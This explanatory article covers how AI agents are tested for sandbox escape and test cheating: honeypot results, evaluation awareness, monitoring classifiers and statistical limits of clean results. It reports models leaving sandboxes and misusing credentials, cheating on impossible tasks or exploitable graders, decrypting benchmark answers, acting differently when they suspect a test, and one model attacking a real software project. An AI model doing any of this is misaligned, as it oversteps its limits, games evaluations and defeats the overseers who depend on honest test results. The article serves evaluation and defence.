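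Each scenario puts an agent in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and gives it an ordinary software or operations task. A honeypot sits outside the sandbox as a lure, such as a file, login details or a simulated internet service that would help the agent finish the task. The instructions may include a deadline or a request for a thorough search, but never permission to leave the sandbox. The weakened sandboxes run inside a stronger one so that an escape can't affect real systems (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

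The test separately counts three kinds of behaviour: reaching outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Anthropic calls the third "misaligned use". The distinction matters because an agent might look outside the sandbox to find out why its tools have failed, which is less serious than taking somebody's login details.

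*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for six models on more than 1,700 scenarios. The models were tested without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. The four newest, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios each. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

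Anthropic is not sure why the newer models did better, but its researchers think training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped. A separate test with over 1,800 scenarios showed a similar improvement. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of cases, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

Siren also measured how much various changes reduced reaching outside.

| Change | Reduction in reaching outside |
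|---|---|
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules | 68% to 96% of the original rate |
| Remove text that grants broad authority or asks for a thorough search | 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models |
| Provide a tool for reporting problems | 7 to 33 percentage points |
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | At most 6 percentage points |

Much of the reaching outside therefore seems to come from instructions that a model could read as permission. One of the six rules tells the agent to stop and say so if it needs something it doesn't have. Similarly, the reporting tool lets the agent report a weakness instead of exploiting it or giving up on the task.

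Anthropic also tested auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. When auto mode was combined with the rules and the reporting tool, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any barrier, because every barrier in Siren has a hole. Anthropic itself warns that the percentages do not predict how often escapes happen in real use, and that the rules do not replace correct configuration and patching. An agent that follows the rules 98% of the time will still eventually find the hole in a weak sandbox.

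A team could also use planted leaks to test its own audit. Suppose it plants ten in an environment, and the audit finds eight of them along with four real leaks. If real leaks are as easy to find as planted ones, the audit has found about 80% of the real ones, so there were probably about five and one remains. But real leaks are likely to be harder to find, because people can only plant leaks they have thought of, so this estimate is best treated as a minimum.

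### Models that notice the test

A model may behave better in Siren because it suspects that the open door is a trap. AISI, an outside evaluator, ran into the same problem after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test. Newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

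The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which added one line to the prompt of a honeypot task, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and this one covers a single environment.

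Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the environments in peralice's own honeypot benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable grader. It may have learned to avoid what looks like a honeypot more than it has learned to avoid cheating.

A model that recognises a test may use that knowledge to cheat rather than become more careful. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

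To correct for awareness, an evaluator needs to know how often it occurs and how much it changes. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the runs and always behaves well in those. If the observed rate of misbehaviour is r, the rate in the remaining runs is

r₀ = r/(1 − a).

In Anthropic's general audits of Mythos 5.2, researchers looked for signs that the model suspected a test, both in its internals and in its output. They linked this suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of the records. If the same share applied to Siren, and every case behind a 1.6% rate came from the other runs, the rate among those other runs would be 2.8%, which is still low. If the model suspected a test in 95% of runs, that rate would be 32%.

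cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes the criticism that Anthropic reports how common awareness is but gives little indication of how it affects behaviour, or even in which direction. Experiments like peralice's, which change only what the model believes about being tested, are a way to find out. Making tests more realistic is harder, because real details can also tell an agent where it is, as they did when an agent in AISI's sandbox identified the institute.

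### Checks before and during a run

NIST advises evaluators to make sure that tasks and graders capture what they intend and resist gaming. It mentions a useful test of both: researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. No honest attempt can pass an impossible task, so every pass shows that the model cheated and that there was an opening that allowed it. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

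A similar but easier check is to submit an empty answer, which should get no points. In KernelBench, an output of all zeros passed several problems. Neither check will find an exploit that requires some legitimate work on the task first.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed how it prepares and monitors its own tests, after the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. It had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same practices as its own staff:

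- Keep the sandbox offline by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it gets out.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet".
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it goes beyond its limits.

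The second of these is an audit by the model that will spend thousands of runs in the sandbox, since it may find weaknesses that an older model would miss. The audit works only if the model tries hard and reports honestly. The wording of the fourth matters because the earlier prompts had falsely claimed that there was no internet access, so a model could mistake the real systems it found for part of a simulation.

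Impossible tasks are useful for catching cheating in a sealed environment, but they are dangerous in a large training run or a capability test because they encourage agents to look for a workaround. Every task in those two settings should therefore have a solution.

Anthropic also built a classifier that flags aggressive probing or unexpected internet access by the agent. It can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. The version used in training is different, because a model that lost reward whenever the classifier flagged it might learn to evade the classifier instead of stopping the behaviour.

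Training environments need their own checks. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repair. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept some faulty environments in use longer.

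Searching the records afterwards is a last resort, because it can find an escape only after it has happened. The wider search in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) first filtered about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. Such a filter makes a huge search practical, but it will miss an exploit that never touches the internet, such as a change to a local grader.

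### What a clean result proves

Suppose an agent escapes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no escapes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 test runs produce no escapes, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is about 1%, which would mean about 100 escapes in 10,000 later runs. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an escape.

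Anthropic's incidents show how easily a test can miss a rare problem. Its first search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have found none about 96% of the time, and an evaluator would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The number of independent runs can be far smaller than the total. With all of Siren's mitigations in place, five models had no misaligned use in about 1,700 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 0.18% on the rate. But those scenarios share 26 sandboxes. If the sandbox alone decided the outcome, there would be only 26 independent results, and the bound would be about 11%. The right bound is somewhere in between. The problem is worse when agents can communicate, because one agent's discovery can turn hundreds of otherwise clean runs into escapes at once, as happened on OpenAI's message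 board.

The meaning of a clean result also depends on whether the evaluator would notice an escape. If a monitor catches only a share s of escapes, the upper bound on the escape rate after n clean runs becomes 3/(sn). With a monitor that catches half of escapes, 300 clean runs are consistent with an escape rate as high as 2%.

Even with a perfect monitor and independent runs, a test supports conclusions only about later runs of the same kind, and developers usually go on to use agents for harder tasks. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks. If it had about 275 scored cases, like the two DeepSeek models, the 95% upper bound on its exploit rate was about 1.1%. On the harder versions, its exploit rate was 1.8%.

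Longer runs carry more risk because each step is another chance to escape. If 300 runs of 100 steps are all clean, that makes 30,000 clean steps, and the bound is 0.01% per step. Over a run of 5,000 steps, that bound allows up to a 39% chance of an escape. This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, but late steps may be riskier than early ones, because OpenAI's agents often turned to forbidden methods only after permitted ones had failed.

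A newer model can find leaks that older models missed. On SandboxEscapeBench's level 4 tasks, for example, every model failed except Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Even if a test finds no leaks, developers therefore need to repeat it for each new model and whenever they change the model's tools, instructions or budget.

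### Layers with few public tests

Public tests are most common where a failure is easy to reproduce. Anyone can rerun a grader on a suspicious answer or send a false proof to several proof checkers. SandboxEscapeBench tests escapes from containers but not from virtual machines. A general test is harder to write for shared services because each developer connects sandboxes to different ones. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents escaped through the package store.

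Hardware has the fewest tests of this kind. BenchJack and the hacker-fixer loops examine benchmark software, and SandboxEscapeBench excludes hardware side channels. The studies of AI agents and hardware leaks tested whether agents could use these leaks, not whether they would do so during ordinary work.

A complete search for rowhammer faults is slow, and running the attack can crash a machine that others are using. The result for one memory module also may not hold for another.

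A clean result is especially weak evidence here because it depends so heavily on the attack method. On NVIDIA's A6000 graphics card, researchers found only a few bit flips in 2025 and thousands of times as many a year later, with a better method. For the cards on which they found none in 2025, the result shows only that the older method failed.
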